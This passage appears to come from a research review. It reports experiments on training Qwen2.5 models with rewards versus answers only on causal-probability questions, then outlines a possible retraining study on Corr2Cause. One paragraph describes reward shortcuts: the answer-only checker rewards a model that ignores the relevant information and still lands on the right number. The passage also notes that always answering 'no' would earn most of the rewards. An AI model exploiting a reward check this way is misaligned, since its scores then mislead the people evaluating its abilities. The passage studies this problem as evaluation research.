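Lu and colleagues varied model size and question type. Each question describes a graph of ten variables with all its probabilities and asks for another probability. *Association* questions ask what observing one variable reveals about another, *intervention* questions ask what happens if someone sets a variable to a value, and *counterfactual* questions ask what would have happened in an observed case if a variable had been different. For each type, they trained Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 questions, either with rewards or to output the correct answer directly. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the correct one.

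| Model size | Intervention: rewards | Answers only | Association: rewards | Answers only | Counterfactual: rewards | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 50.0 | 56.4 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| 7B | 90.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 40.4 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| 32B | 97.4 | 69.8 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 16.4 | 18.1 |

Rewards worked much better for the two larger models on questions about interventions and associations. They didn't help the smallest model (3B), and they didn't help any model on counterfactual questions. Rewards can only reinforce good reasoning that already occurs some of the time. The 3B model rarely got a correct answer by working through the problem, and after training it usually just stated a number. In a sample of solutions to counterfactual questions, Lu and colleagues found none that attempted the right method, before or after training.

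The larger models' advantage also extended to other types of question. A 7B model trained with rewards on association questions scored 87.5% on intervention questions, compared with 60.7% for one trained on answers alone.

These comparisons change two things at once, because the models trained with rewards also wrote out their reasoning. Lu and colleagues therefore trained another 7B model on written solutions. To get these solutions, they had the original model attempt each question 32 times and kept the attempts with correct answers. The table shows accuracy on intervention questions by the number of variables that matter for the answer.

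| 7B model | 1–2 variables | 3–4 variables | 5–10 variables | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasons first | 61.5 | 52.0 | 16.1 | 51.0 |
| Trained on answers only | 99.1 | 13.1 | 16.4 | 58.2 |
| Trained on its own correct reasoning | 96.6 | 70.3 | 21.6 | 75.8 |
| Trained with rewards | 99.9 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 90.4 |

Training on answers alone gave almost perfect scores on the simplest questions but very poor scores on larger ones. With three or four relevant variables, the model did far worse than a model without this training that was allowed to reason. Training on reasoning steps removed most of this weakness, and training with rewards improved scores further, especially on the largest problems. On association questions, however, training on written reasoning did no better than training on answers (both scored 40.4%), while training with rewards scored 57.4%.

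Rewards can reinforce shortcuts too, because a program that checks only the final answer rewards a correct answer equally whether the model used the observation or intervention or ignored it. In many of the test questions, this information hardly changes the probability, so a model can ignore it and still be right. The scores in both tables leave these questions out. The 32B model trained with rewards answered 73.3% of the full counterfactual test correctly, but only 16.4% of the 712 questions where the information mattered.

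This experiment tested whether a skill extends to other types of question and how well it works on larger problems. It didn't change the wording or the names, so it doesn't directly apply to the reworded and renamed Corr2Cause tests.

### What retraining on Corr2Cause would involve

A study of Corr2Cause could borrow Gui and Ji's design. It would fine-tune one model on answers alone or on the steps of the PC algorithm, in each case with fixed or shuffled letters. It would not convert the test items to familiar letters. A third comparison would train on several phrasings of each hypothesis and test on others. BERT and RoBERTa can't write out steps, so the study could use them only in the answer-only conditions.

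A program could write out the reasoning steps for every training item. Adding only these steps would leave the letter-order cue in place, but the model would have to identify the edges with no determined direction, which it can't do from letter order. The steps would not teach the model that "directly affects" means the same as "directly causes".

Reinforcement learning would need a different reward from the one that worked in the studies above, where most questions have numerical answers that are hard to guess. On Corr2Cause, a model that always answers "no" would be rewarded on about 81% of the items. With equal numbers of valid and invalid claims, guessing would still succeed half the time. It might be better to ask for the whole causal graph, with edges left undirected if their direction is undetermined, and reward the model only if the graph is exactly right.

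The model would also need to succeed some of the time before training. Qwen3.5-27B might be suitable, since it already solves many items when the prompt describes the PC algorithm. Smaller models could first learn from written solutions, as Chen and colleagues' models did.
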